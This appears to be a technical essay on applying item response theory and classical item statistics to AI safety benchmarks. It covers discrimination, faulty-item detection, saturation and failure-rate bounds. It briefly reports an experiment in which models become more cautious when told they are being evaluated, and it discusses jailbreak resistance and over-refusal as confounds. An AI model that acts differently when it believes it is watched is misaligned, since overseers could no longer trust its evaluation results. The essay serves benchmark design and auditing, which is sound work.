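Cox's results also show that an item's discrimination depends on both the item and the group tested. The men and women in his samples had nearly the same average score (235.9 and 233.7) and a similar spread, but selecting items using each group's responses produced different tests. With the Davis index, 18% of the items chosen using the men's responses tested application, compared with 31% of those chosen using the women's.

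The two tests had 67 questions in common. Of the 33 questions found only in the test based on men's responses, about 3 were application questions, compared with 16 of the 33 found only in the test based on women's responses. If the students' sex made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 16 would occur about 0.4% of the time. This is stronger evidence than any single row of the table, but application is the category with the largest gap, and the Difference index shows a smaller gap (21% against 27%).

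The comparison between high- and low-scoring men is more striking but less reliable. Analysis made up 10% of the tests for high-scoring men and 19 to 22% of the tests for low-scoring men. For these smaller groups, Cox calculated each index from 73 students at the top and 73 at the bottom, so a typical question's Difference index has a standard error of 7 to 8 points, nearly as large as the average index of about 9. Chance therefore determined much of the selection. This may explain why the tests for low-scoring men resemble the pool so closely, since a nearly random selection would also resemble it.

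Difficulty doesn't explain the drop in analysis questions either. High-scoring men passed 68% of them, a lower rate than in any other category. Pass rates closer to 50% leave more room for a large Difference index, but analysis questions had the smallest average index, 5.9 compared with 9.5 to 10.2 for the others. Perhaps analysis questions measured something that didn't vary with the total score among the best students. The drop was smaller for high-scoring women, to 13 or 16%.

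These are classical indices, which depend on the group by construction. The average Difference index was 20.3 among all men but only 9.0 among the high scorers and 8.5 among the low scorers, mainly because scores varied less than half as much within those groups. In the two-parameter model from item response theory, an item's difficulty and discrimination should be the same in every group, apart from the choice of scale. Using that model would remove most of this general decline.

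With the item response model, however, the selected content still depends on which models are tested. Suppose a benchmark's fraud prompts have a difficulty of 0, its weapons prompts have a difficulty of 2, and all of them have a discrimination of *a* = 1.5. For models at a trait level of 0, a fraud prompt provides 0.56 units of Fisher information and a weapons prompt provides 0.10. For models at a trait level of 2, the figures reverse. An evaluator would therefore keep the fraud prompts after calibrating on the weaker models and the weapons prompts after calibrating on the stronger ones, even if every item parameter were known exactly and never changed.

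The parameters also stay the same only if the statistical model is correct, including its assumption of a single trait. How well one trait describes a set of tests depends on the models tested. Wang calculated an effective number of dimensions for his 12 benchmarks, which would be 1 if all the scores were perfectly correlated and 12 if they were uncorrelated. It was 2.1 among 295 models of widely varying ability and 4.8 among the top half. Large differences in overall level hide the other differences, as with Hattie's ten pupils from different school grades.

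Safety benchmarks could behave similarly. If the calibration cohort ranges from models with almost no safety training to very cautious ones, nearly every prompt may seem to measure the same overall tendency to refuse. A single discrimination parameter would then fit that cohort well but miss the differences between current models, which may matter more to an evaluator.

Translating items can also change their parameters. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared versions of a mathematics benchmark in 11 languages and a knowledge benchmark in seven, using about a hundred models for each. Whether the parameters and the subsets chosen with them carried over between languages depended on the type of item response model, the subject and the individual item. The instability came from particular items rather than affecting a whole language equally. An evaluator therefore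 can't assume that the most discriminating English prompts will remain so after translation.

### How much of an item's discrimination is luck

Even within one population, a small cohort gives unreliable estimates of discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models in half and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second, averaging over ten splits.

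| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

An item's estimated discrimination reflects both its true discrimination and chance patterns in the responses. Choosing the items with the highest estimates favours those whose estimates are inflated by chance, and that inflation doesn't carry over to the other models.

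Priors improve retention partly by lowering the first estimate. The percentages therefore show that the estimates became more realistic, but not necessarily that the evaluator chose better items. They also don't show how many items would be in the top 25 in both halves, or whether the two sets of 25 would have the same mix of harms.

Moderate losses of discrimination still matter for precision because Fisher information depends on the square of the discrimination, *a*. An item that retains 76% of its discrimination has about 58% of the expected information at its peak, one that retains 68% has about 46%, and one that retains 28%, the figure without priors, has about 8%. If the HarmBench estimates with priors give a standard error of 0.5, the true value is therefore probably closer to 0.66, at least for models near the items' difficulty.

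This error becomes very small with enough models, at least for estimates of difficulty. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used the responses of 1,000 openly available models to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. Difficulties estimated from a random half of the models correlated at 0.992 with those estimated from the other half. The study doesn't show the same for discrimination, which is generally harder to estimate. The 1,000 models also covered only 50 combinations of base family and size, so each half contained models closely related to some in the other.

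Safety studies have far fewer models to work with. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four common ways of fitting item response models, using simulated response matrices based on six language model benchmarks, under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become impractical for large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities weren't normally distributed.

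Safety data often cover few models, or models that mostly score near the top. Few models were tested on SafetyBench, and on Anthropic Red Team most models passed nearly everything while a few did much worse. In data like the Anthropic Red Team results, an item's estimated discrimination may depend heavily on how those few weaker models responded.

Testing more models makes item selection depend less on chance, but it doesn't make the selected content more balanced. If one kind of content really discriminates better among the models tested, noise in the estimates partly hides the difference and brings the selected mix closer to the pool's. With more accurate estimates, the same rule would select that content more consistently.

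### Newer and stronger models

Random halves of one cohort of models resemble each other, so split-half tests don't show whether a selection of items will work for the next generation of models. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their item parameters are specific to the cohort that produced them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that short tests for new settings, such as languages with fewer resources, would need their own calibration and validation.

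The most relevant evidence comes from methods that predict a model's full score from a subset of items. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. Fitting a regression on a random sample of items to predict the rest did better than most of the more elaborate methods. All the methods relied on the new model resembling earlier ones, and they were markedly less accurate for models stronger than those used to develop them. On these stronger models, few methods beat the simplest approach of using the average score on a random sample as the estimate.

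Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also developed a method that adjusts the predictions with a correction from survey statistics. It consistently did better than the random-sample average, even for stronger models, but the gains were modest. They conclude that prediction fails for frontier models, where evaluators need it most because the new models' capabilities are unknown.

Safety scores don't necessarily rise with capability, so these results may not carry over exactly. But the two-parameter model predicts a similar loss if newer models are safer, because steep items give almost no information about models far above their difficulty. Nearly all the older models failed the prompts that could distinguish between these safer models, so the selection procedure would probably have dropped those prompts for doing little to separate the older models.

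Selecting items by their text avoids this dependence on past responses. Ling and colleagues suggest that it may be more robust when models' behaviour changes, but they point out that prompts with different wording can test similar abilities. Some evidence suggests that coverage can last as models change. Wang divided his models into four periods and chose seven benchmarks for their spectral coverage in each. The chosen benchmarks covered 93 to 97% of the variation in the other periods, almost as much as in their own. However, he chose whole benchmarks for their coverage, and the coverage of individual items chosen for discrimination may not last as well.

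An evaluator can restore precision by recalibrating on newer models and selecting items again. The new test will probably contain different items, and if discrimination shifts between kinds of content as it did between Cox's groups of students, it will also contain a different mix of harms. If a developer's score then improves from one edition to the next, its model might be safer, or the new edition might include fewer prompts of the kind the model fails.

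## What a high or low discrimination value reveals about an item

Dropping items with low discrimination can remove sound content. But benchmarks also contain faulty items, and checking for low discrimination is one of the easiest ways to find them.

One AIR-Bench prompt, written in Australian slang, asks for a graphic-novel character who is a South Asian "bird" (a woman) and schemes her way up the corporate ladder. It is meant to test whether a model perpetuates negative stereotypes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) found that models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better than models that understood the request.

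### How low discrimination exposes faults

A developer who publishes only an average score assumes that the average contains all the information the items provide about a model's level. Truong and colleagues prove that if this is true, and responses to different items are independent at a given level, then all items have the same discrimination and no two of them correlate negatively. An item that correlates negatively with the rest therefore suggests that either the item or the assumption is wrong.

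They applied this to nine benchmarks, only one of which, AIR-Bench, was about safety. They ranked each benchmark's items by their average correlation with the other items, and experts reviewed the 50 lowest. The highest rate of confirmed faults on any benchmark was 42 of the 50 items, or 84%.

The faults were ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors. Grading errors are hard to find without reading the models' answers. In one AIR-Bench item, the user asks how a family restaurant in Mumbai could start keeping its accounts digitally, and the judge passed any answer that mentioned consulting a professional.

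Such faults can change a ranking. Correcting the faulty items in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. An evaluator who keeps only highly discriminating items would drop many faulty ones without having to look for them, which is the best argument for selecting items this way.

The 84% needs to be compared with the share of faulty items a reviewer would find without using any statistic, which can be high. When reviewers checked the first 100 items of GSM8K, they found about 30 faulty, nearly all because of grading.

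There is also some evidence that items with good statistics make better tests. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) used item parameters to select smaller sets of items from 11 capability benchmarks, and the resulting model rankings agreed better with human preferences. However, it estimated four parameters per item from only 12 models' results. Human preference is also a questionable standard for safety, since people may prefer a model because it is more capable.

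### A detection method based on pairs of items

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, look for items with a wrong answer key, faulty grading, ambiguous wording, or content outside the construct. They reason that if most items measure one trait, a model that passes one item should be more likely to pass any other.

The method scores each pair of items with a statistic called the signed isotonic *R*². It finds the non-decreasing function that best predicts the second item's result from the first, calculates the share of the second item's variance that this prediction explains, and attaches a sign for the direction of the association. An item's score is its average over all its pairs, and reviewers start with the lowest-scoring items.

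Suppose two items are scored pass or fail. Half the models pass item 1, and 80% of those also pass item 2, compared with 40% of the models that fail item 1. The best predictions for item 2 are therefore 0.8 and 0.4. Item 2 has a pass rate of 0.6, so its variance is 0.24. Both predictions are 0.2 from the pass rate, so they explain 0.2² = 0.04 of that variance, or 17% of it. If item 2's answer key were reversed, models that passed item 1 would do worse on item 2. No rising function of the item 1 score could then predict item 2 better than its average does, so such a function would explain none of the variance.

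The table compares this statistic with three older ones. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Statistic | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | MMLU, five subjects | Tests taken by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic *R*² | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Average correlation with each other item | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
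| Correlation with total of the other items | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination *a* (two-parameter model) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The new statistic is clearly better than *a* on high-school mathematics and about equal to it on GSM8K. It also had the best average rank when Hardy and colleagues repeated the comparison on random samples of 50 models and 200 items, which are closer in size to many safety studies.

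These rates are probably too favourable. The labels for the five MMLU subjects come from the review by Truong and colleagues, who gave experts only the items with the lowest correlations. The experts would not have seen a faulty item with normal correlations, so it would have counted as good. Also, none of the datasets is a safety benchmark.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many items are faulty. GSM8K has 88 known faults among 997 items. If the scores of sound and faulty items both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detection rate of 0.87 means that about 30 of the 50 most suspicious items would be faulty. In a benchmark of the same size with only ten faulty items, about five of the 50 would be, so an evaluator who deleted all 50 would lose about 45 sound items.

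### When an item discriminates too well

The educational researcher Geoff Masters saw both extremes in language tests. *Undesirable Item Discrimination* (Masters, 1993), a note from 1987, describes listening tests that a Dutch institute gave to Dutch students and to native speakers of the same age. One item discriminated unusually poorly. The speaker in the recording had contradicted himself, so even native speakers couldn't tell what he meant.

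Another item, in a German test, discriminated unusually well. The recording was a conversation about German politics, which the German students already knew about. The item therefore separated the two groups partly by their knowledge of German politics, not only by their command of German. The test's developer deleted both items.

Masters (1988), in *Item discrimination*, argues that an item can have high discrimination because it also measures a second, unwanted trait that correlates positively with the intended one. People with more of the intended trait then get an extra advantage that the item shouldn't give them. His examples of unwanted traits include having had the chance to learn the material and being good at taking tests. He warns that treating the most discriminating items as the best encourages this kind of bias, and that weighting items by their discrimination may compound it.

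*Item discrimination or slope estimation*, in the manual for the Rasch modeling program Winsteps, treats very high discrimination as a less serious problem. It states that very low discrimination degrades measurement, whereas very high discrimination only makes the standard errors too small and the reliability too high. This is reasonable if discrimination is high because the items contain little noise. But the manual adds that very high discrimination usually means an item is malfunctioning in some way, and refers readers to Masters.

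A calculation shows how a second trait can make each item look better while making the test worse. Suppose half the items in a large pool are clean. Each correlates at 0.51 with the intended trait, and the rest of its variance is noise. The other half are contaminated, meaning they depend equally on the intended trait and general capability. The two traits correlate at 0.50, and each contaminated item correlates at 0.62 with each trait.

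A single contaminated item measures the intended trait better than a single clean one (0.62 against 0.51). Its advantage in discrimination is even larger because the pool's total score also partly reflects capability. Measured against that total, *a* is about 1.70 for contaminated items and 0.95 for clean ones, so contaminated items have about three times the peak Fisher information. The next table compares four ten-item tests. Its middle column shows the share of score variance that comes from capability differences between models that are equal on the intended trait.

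| Test of ten items | Variance from capability alone | Correlation with the intended trait |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clean | 0% | 0.88 |
| Five of each, equal weights | 8% | 0.88 |
| Five of each, weighted by *a* | 12% | 0.87 |
| Ten contaminated (highest *a*) | 23% | 0.83 |

Noise differs from item to item, so it partly averages out over the test, but the effect of capability doesn't because it is the same in every contaminated item. When the two-parameter model estimates a model's level, it weights each pass by the item's *a*, which raises the share of variance due to capability from 8% to 12%. Selecting items by *a* raises it to 23%.

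The correlation falls only from 0.88 to 0.83 because capability and the intended trait are correlated in this cohort. The larger danger is that a developer might change one without the other. If a new model is one standard deviation more capable but has the same level of the intended trait, its expected score rises by 0.55 standard deviations on the test with the highest discrimination, but doesn't change on the clean test.

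### General capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly whole safety benchmarks depend on capability. It combined each of 26 chat models' results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score, then correlated these with their scores on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

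Other benchmarks had low or negative correlations with capability. The correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.43 for resisting three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and the correlation was −0.67 for avoiding sycophancy (the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer). The sign can differ within one benchmark. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was −0.37 for questions that lack the information needed to answer them and 0.77 for questions that supply it.

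These results show that capability contaminates the scores of whole benchmarks, but the models tested are now several generations old. The most discriminating items within a safety benchmark are plausibly also the most dependent on capability, but Ren and colleagues didn't test individual items. Models that understand the AIR-Bench prompt about the "bird" do worse on it, which shows that comprehension can affect a single safety item.

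A strong correlation with capability isn't always a fault. The correlation was −0.88 on WMDP's biology questions, which are designed so that models with more hazardous knowledge score worse. The German test, by contrast, was not meant to measure knowledge of politics.

### Readiness to refuse anything

A model's refusal of a harmful request doesn't show whether the model recognized the harm or refuses many things. The negative correlation between scores on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks suggests that general strictness explains much of the difference between models.

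Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment that tested whether auditors could detect models that behave differently during an evaluation. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied to every item, the models' estimated trait level on a set of HarmBench requests rose by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise a model's chance of passing an item with *a* = 1 from 50% to 84%.

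This shows that a blanket instruction can greatly improve a refusal score, but not how much of any one item's discrimination comes from general caution. To find out, an evaluator could pair each harmful request with a harmless one in similar words. If the models that refuse the harmful request also tend to refuse the harmless one, the item mostly separates cautious models from less cautious ones.

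### Judge artefacts

The Mumbai restaurant prompt shows that a judge can get a safety item wrong, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell showed that changing the scoring rule can change scores more than changing the prompts. A judge's errors could plausibly make items more discriminating, though neither result shows that they do.

A simple string-matching judge searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot help with that". It would fail a model that declines in unusual words and pass one that apologizes and then gives the harmful answer. If a model habitually responds in one of these ways, the judge will make the same error on many items. Scores on those items would then correlate strongly with one another and with the total, so the items would appear to discriminate well. Screening for low discrimination would miss this fault because it only detects items whose scores don't correlate with the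 rest.

The factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. The benchmarks in each factor share a type of judge: string matching for the two in the contextual-harm factor, language models for the four in the refusal factor, and smaller trained scoring models for the two in the truthfulness factor. But the content of the four refusal benchmarks is enough to explain why they group together. The other four can form two pairs in only three ways, so they would match the type of judge by chance one time in three. Scoring the stored answers again with a different judge and repeating the analysis would test the explanation.

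### Why a rare hazard can look like a fault

In the invented pool with 60 items for trait A and 20 each for B and C, a sound A item had an item-total correlation of 0.51 and a sound B item had one of 0.28. If the judge of one A item reverses its verdict at random for 24% of the models, and about half the models pass the item, its correlation with every other item falls to 52% of the original value. Its item-total correlation falls to 0.28, the same as that of a sound B item.

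An item may have a low discrimination value because its scoring is wrong or because it measures something that the pool mostly leaves out. The value can be the same in both cases because it measures only how well the item agrees with the pool. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a low item-total correlation may reflect a varied test instead of an invalid item. They also warn that relying on average correlations between items can lead evaluators to select redundant items and narrow the construct.

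Small cohorts make the distinction harder. The AIR-Bench analysis used 41 models. In 95% of samples of that size, the estimated correlation with the total would fall between about −0.03 and 0.54 for an item whose true correlation is 0.28, and between 0.24 and 0.71 for one whose true correlation is 0.51. Many sound B items would therefore look faulty, and some faulty A items would go undetected.

Hardy and colleagues recommend applying their method within topics if a test measures several things. This helps when a topic has enough items. In the invented pool, for example, the sound B item correlates at 0.30 with the other B items, while the faulty A item correlates at only 0.16 with the other A items. But if a benchmark has just one or two prompts about a rare hazard, there is no group to compare them with, so someone has to read them.

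### From a flag to a decision

An evaluator should therefore use discrimination values to decide which items to review, not to judge the items. The evaluator first calculates each item's correlation with the other items in its blueprint category and flags the lowest and highest values. Winsteps gives 0.5 to 2 as a rough useful range for discrimination when the average is 1. The evaluator should also flag items whose results correlate more strongly with a capability score, or with refusals of harmless requests, than the results of similar items do. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because their detection rate rose with the number and variety of models.

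Next, a reviewer who knows the subject reads the prompt, the scoring rule and a selection of answers. For an item with low discrimination, the most useful answers are failures by models that usually pass and passes by models that usually fail. For an item with very high discrimination, the reviewer compares passing and failing answers to see what actually separates them. Mixing in some unflagged items without identifying them would show how common faults are across the benchmark and keep the reviewer from assuming that every item is faulty.

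A language model can do a first check for invalid items. On the first 100 GSM8K items, 98% of the items that OpenAI's o1 called invalid were invalid. That result may not hold for safety items, where a language model may make the same mistakes as the original judge.

The decision then depends on what the reviewer finds.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The key is wrong or the judge misreads answers | Repair the scoring and rescore the stored answers |
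| The prompt is ambiguous or incoherent | Rewrite it and test the models again, or replace it |
| The item is sound, but its content is outside the blueprint | Remove it |
| The item is sound and covers a hazard in the blueprint | Keep it, however low its discrimination |
| The item separates models by an unwanted trait | Repair it if possible, otherwise replace it |

Wherever possible, a replacement should cover the same hazard as the item it replaces, or the blueprint will have a gap. The "bird" prompt only needs to be reworded in plain English. It would then ask for a scheming South Asian businesswoman, and models could no longer pass by misreading it. The evaluator would have to collect new answers from every model, and the new item might still have low discrimination, but the slang would no longer be the reason.

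## Items that every model passes, and tests read against a standard

An item can be sound and still have zero discrimination, like the nerve agent item that all six models in the invented matrix passed. Each pass is still evidence about that model. Suppose a regulator believes, before testing, that one model in ten has a serious fault that makes it explain how to make chemical weapons. A model with the fault fails the item 90% of the time, and a model without it always passes. After a pass, the probability that the model has the fault falls from 10% to 1.1%. This probability falls equally for all six models, so the item doesn't help the regulator tell which is safest.

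The pass is evidence only because a faulty model would probably have failed. If the prompt were so garbled that no model could answer it, or if the judge passed every answer, faulty models would pass too and the probability would stay at 10%. The response matrix would still show a column of ones, just as it does when the item works and every model tested is safe. An item used to test models against a standard therefore has to separate safe models from unsafe ones, but the unsafe ones don't have to be among the models tested.

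### Criterion-referenced measurement

Educational testers met this problem when some teaching became so effective that nearly all students scored close to perfect. The educational researcher James Popham tells the story in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing them with earlier trainees, which suited a military that had a limited number of places to fill. He later worked on programmed instruction, whose developers revised their materials until nearly every student mastered them. Comparing one student's score with another's then meant little. In 1963 Glaser proposed comparing each score with the skill or body of knowledge that the test covered, and he called this criterion-referenced measurement.

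Popham gives the example of a spelling test that contains a representative sample of the 250 difficult words a class studied that year. A student who spells 90% of the sample correctly has probably mastered about 90% of the list. That score could be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how other students did, but their results don't change how much of the list this student knows. Popham adds that early writers, including himself, were unclear about whether "criterion" meant the domain or the required level of performance. A safety standard needs both a domain and a level, as in "refuses at least 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons."

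In 1969, Popham and T. R. Husek worked out what this meant for individual items. *A Comparison of Three Bases for Determining Item Discrimination* (Gordon, 1976) summarizes their argument. The traditional indices rate an item as good only if people's results on it vary, but an item in a criterion-referenced test might be very good even if everyone answered it correctly. Popham and Husek concluded that these indices were inappropriate for such tests.

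Hambleton and Novick warned in *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972) that a test built for ranking is awkward to use for deciding whether a standard has been met, because the way its developers select items will very likely leave many objectives with few items or none.

Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, rejected the view that items could do without variance, calling it an error because it judges items by the statistics of a sample. The regulator's example suggests that each side was partly right. Scores on the nerve agent item don't need to vary among the six models tested, but the item would be worthless if they didn't vary across some wider range of models.

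### Comparing results before and after training

In 1966, Cox and Vargas had already proposed a way to look for that wider variation. Their pretest-posttest index is the share of students who pass an item after instruction minus the share who pass it before. A model developer could calculate the same index from models before and after safety training. The table shows how this index could differ from the upper-minus-lower index for four invented items.

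| Item | Pass rate before safety training | Pass rate after | Pretest-posttest index | Upper-minus-lower index after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent recipe, plain request | 10% | 100% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Phishing email, inside a role-play | 5% | 50% | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Garbled request that no model can answer | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Nerve agent recipe, written in a cipher | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

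The pretest-posttest index distinguishes the plain nerve agent request from the garbled one, which the upper-minus-lower index can't do. But the pretest-posttest index has the same value for the request in cipher as for the garbled one. An evaluator who kept only items with a high pretest-posttest index would drop the cipher request, which reveals a dangerous failure, because safety training had not fixed that failure.

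Gordon compared the pretest-posttest index with the upper-minus-lower index and a third index, which subtracts the pass rate of novices from that of experts. He used 240 true-false items and 60 multiple-choice items from courses on educational testing. No two of the indices shared more than 45% of their variance. For multiple-choice items, the upper-minus-lower and pretest-posttest indices were not significantly related. When Gordon selected the best half of these items by each index, the selections overlapped no more than chance could explain, yet the resulting tests did not differ significantly in reliability.

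The method attracted many followers, and van der Linden (1981), in *A latent trait look at pretest-posttest validation of criterion-referenced test items*, listed its faults. It requires two rounds of testing, and its pass rates depend on the population tested. It gives only global information about discriminating power, weights items implicitly, and maximizes posttest scores, which is meaningless. The last fault would be serious in a safety benchmark, because a developer who selects prompts that models fail before safety training and pass after it will produce a benchmark on which trained models score well.

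Van der Linden proposed using each item's Fisher information at the mastery score, the trait level that separates passing from failing. Suppose that safety training raises models' trait level from −3 to 2, and that the mastery score is 0. Two items follow the two-parameter model and both have a discrimination of *a* = 3, but their difficulties are −1.5 and 0. Their pretest-posttest indices are 0.99 and 1.00, because nearly all models fail both items before training and pass both afterwards. At the mastery score, however, the easier item provides 0.10 units of information and the harder one provides 2.25. Only the harder item is much help in judging whether a model is just above or just below the standard.

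This proposal also separates an item's value for testing models against a standard from its value for ranking them. If all current models are at level 3 and the standard is at 0, an item with *a* = 2 and difficulty 0 provides 1 unit of information at the standard but only 0.01 units about differences among the current models. The usual selection rules would drop this item, but a rule based on the mastery score would keep it.

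Selecting items by their information at the mastery score also has limits. It needs a calibration cohort with some models near or below the standard, because an evaluator can't estimate the parameters of an item that every model passes. It also treats the standard as a point on a single scale. A model with a high overall trait level might still not refuse requests for nerve agents, and the items with the most information at the mastery score might not include any such requests.

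### How much a perfect record proves

An evaluator can avoid item parameters altogether by sampling prompts at random. If a model would fail a share *p* of the prompts in a domain, it passes *n* randomly drawn prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would give a perfect record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

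| Prompts passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound is about 3/*n* when *n*, the number of prompts, is more than a few dozen. A model that passes all 18 or so AIR-Bench prompts in one category could still fail up to 15% of similar requests, so even a full benchmark can give weak assurance about a single hazard.

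Allowing no failures can also fail good models. A model that fails only 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 prompts. The evaluator could instead draw 473 prompts and allow one failure, which gives the same bound of 1%. The model would then meet the requirement 92% of the time. The evaluator must choose the plan before testing, because drawing more prompts only after a failure gives unsafe models another chance to pass and makes the stated confidence too high.

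The calculation depends on a domain to sample from. Linn wrote in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* (1980) that probability theory supports such inferences if test makers define the domain so completely that they can draw items from it at random. He found few such domains, mostly narrow skills such as arithmetic. No one has a list of all the ways to ask for a nerve agent, so in practice the bound applies to the pool of prompts the evaluator sampled from. Experts have to judge how well that pool represents real requests.

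Linn also limits the conclusion to what a test-taker would do if given all the items under identical conditions. For an AI model, the conditions include the system prompt, the language, and whether the user can argue with a refusal. A perfect record on single requests in English doesn't put an upper limit on how often the model fails in long conversations or in other languages.

Selecting items for discrimination invalidates the calculation, which requires every prompt in the domain to have the same chance of selection. Suppose a domain has 1,000 prompts, of which the calibration models all pass 840, all fail 100, and disagree on 60. The evaluator keeps those 60, and a new model passes them all. The formula gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the new model's failure rate. But if the new model, like the calibration models, passes the 840 and fails the 100, its true failure rate is 10%. A random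 sample of 60 prompts would have included at least one of those 100 more than 99% of the time.

The selected test also leaves out the 840 prompts that every earlier model passed. If a developer changed a model's training in a way that made it answer a tenth of them, none of those 84 failures would appear on the test.

If all the prompts measure one trait, it is reasonable to predict that a model that passes the 60 difficult prompts will also pass the easy ones. However, the predicted failure rate depends heavily on the shape of the curve far from the item's difficulty. A model three units above an item's difficulty fails it 2.7% of the time if *a* is 1.2 but only 0.25% of the time if *a* is 2. For items that every calibration model passed, the responses provide almost no information about *a*, so the prediction depends mainly on the analyst's assumptions. Estimating the failure rate from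 a random sample of prompts doesn't require assuming a single trait or estimating *a*.

### The case for dropping saturated items

Evaluators call an item saturated when nearly all current models pass it. Dropping saturated items saves money, since each one costs as much to run as an item that separates models. The studies of shortened safety tests removed items on which all models scored the same before fitting their statistical models. Saturated items also narrow the gaps between scores. If every model passes 90% of the items, a model that passes half of the rest and a model that passes all of them differ by only five percentage points.

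*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) gives an example from outside safety. It tested 12 models on IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. An item that *k* of the 12 models pass separates *k*(12 − *k*) of the 66 pairs of models. All 12 models passed 143 of the items and none passed another five, so these 148 items, 36.5% of the benchmark, separated no pair. The 134 items passed by four to nine models accounted for 69% of all separations.

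The models' scores ranged from 75.1% to 89.7%. Without the 148 items that every model passed, they would range from 62.8% to 85.7%, and the gap between the best and worst models would grow from 14.5 to 22.9 percentage points. The order of the models would stay the same, but the evidence for it would be no stronger, because the best model passed 59 more items than the worst in either case.

Pall concludes that annotating to cover a domain and annotating to separate systems are different objectives, and that expert work on items every competent model answers correctly "buys descriptive completeness rather than measurement power". That is right if measurement means comparing models. But completeness is more useful to a bank that wants to know whether one model understands the regulations, and the 143 items are part of its evidence.

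Some of those passes may be weak evidence even for the bank. In the part of the benchmark on whether two regulations contradict each other, the correct answer is "no" for 53 of 62 items. A model that always answered "no" would score 85.5%, and two of the 12 models did worse than that. Refusing everything is the equivalent policy on a safety benchmark, so a perfect record is evidence of good judgement only if the test also includes items that policy would fail.

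Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, go further and make discrimination part of the definition of validity. Written with *b* for an item's difficulty, as in the two-parameter model, their definition is

$$B = \sum_j w_j\,\phi(b_j - c)(1 - z_j)$$

Here *B* is the validity of the benchmark and *c* is the capability of frontier models. The function *φ* is highest when an item's difficulty equals *c*. The weight *w* is the item's importance to governance, and *z* is how much developers or their models have already been exposed to the item. As models improve, easy items contribute less, and the valid signal comes increasingly from the hardest ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the variance of the random error in a score is proportional to 1/*B*². They argue that regulators who rely on a benchmark with low *B* therefore have an unreliable basis for approving models.

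The definition works well for ranking frontier models. An item that is far too easy for all of them doesn't help a customer choose which to buy, and the natural remedy is to add new items near their level.

The formula fails when a regulator has to decide about one model. Suppose the evaluator draws 300 new prompts at random from a domain of requests for chemical weapons, and every frontier model refuses them all. If the prompts are far easier than the frontier level, *B* is close to zero and the assumed error is enormous. The weight *w* can't prevent this, because it multiplies a discriminating power close to zero. Yet each model's 300 passes show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of such requests. Ordinary sampling error also shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%, while the formula's assumed error grows. With 300 prompts, the standard error of a pass rate is 2.9 percentage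 points if the true rate is 50% and 0.6 points if it is 99%.

The concern about regulation is still partly justified. Developers may have trained their models on the published prompts, in which case passing them shows little about how the models handle new ones. A saturated benchmark may also be too easy for the standard, for example if it contains only blunt requests while real attackers disguise theirs. Testers can address the first problem with new prompts from the same domain, and the second with prompts as difficult as the attacks the standard is meant to cover. Current models do not have to score differently on either set of prompts.

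Esposito and Zhang themselves point out that a benchmark's producer can shape its results by deciding when to retire saturated or unfavourable items. If saturated prompts are removed and a developer's next model is worse at refusing that kind of request, the failure will go unnoticed. An evaluator can guard against this by keeping some of those prompts to check for regressions.

### What one response can show

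Items that every model "always" passes have often been tested only once per model, as in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Pall used a temperature of zero, at which a model picks the most probable next word at each step. A response at that setting shows the model's most likely answer, but not how often the model would answer differently at the higher temperatures that many applications use.

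Suppose each of 12 models fails an item on 5% of attempts. If each model is tested once, there is a 54% chance that all 12 pass and the item looks saturated. A user who sends the request to one of these models 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

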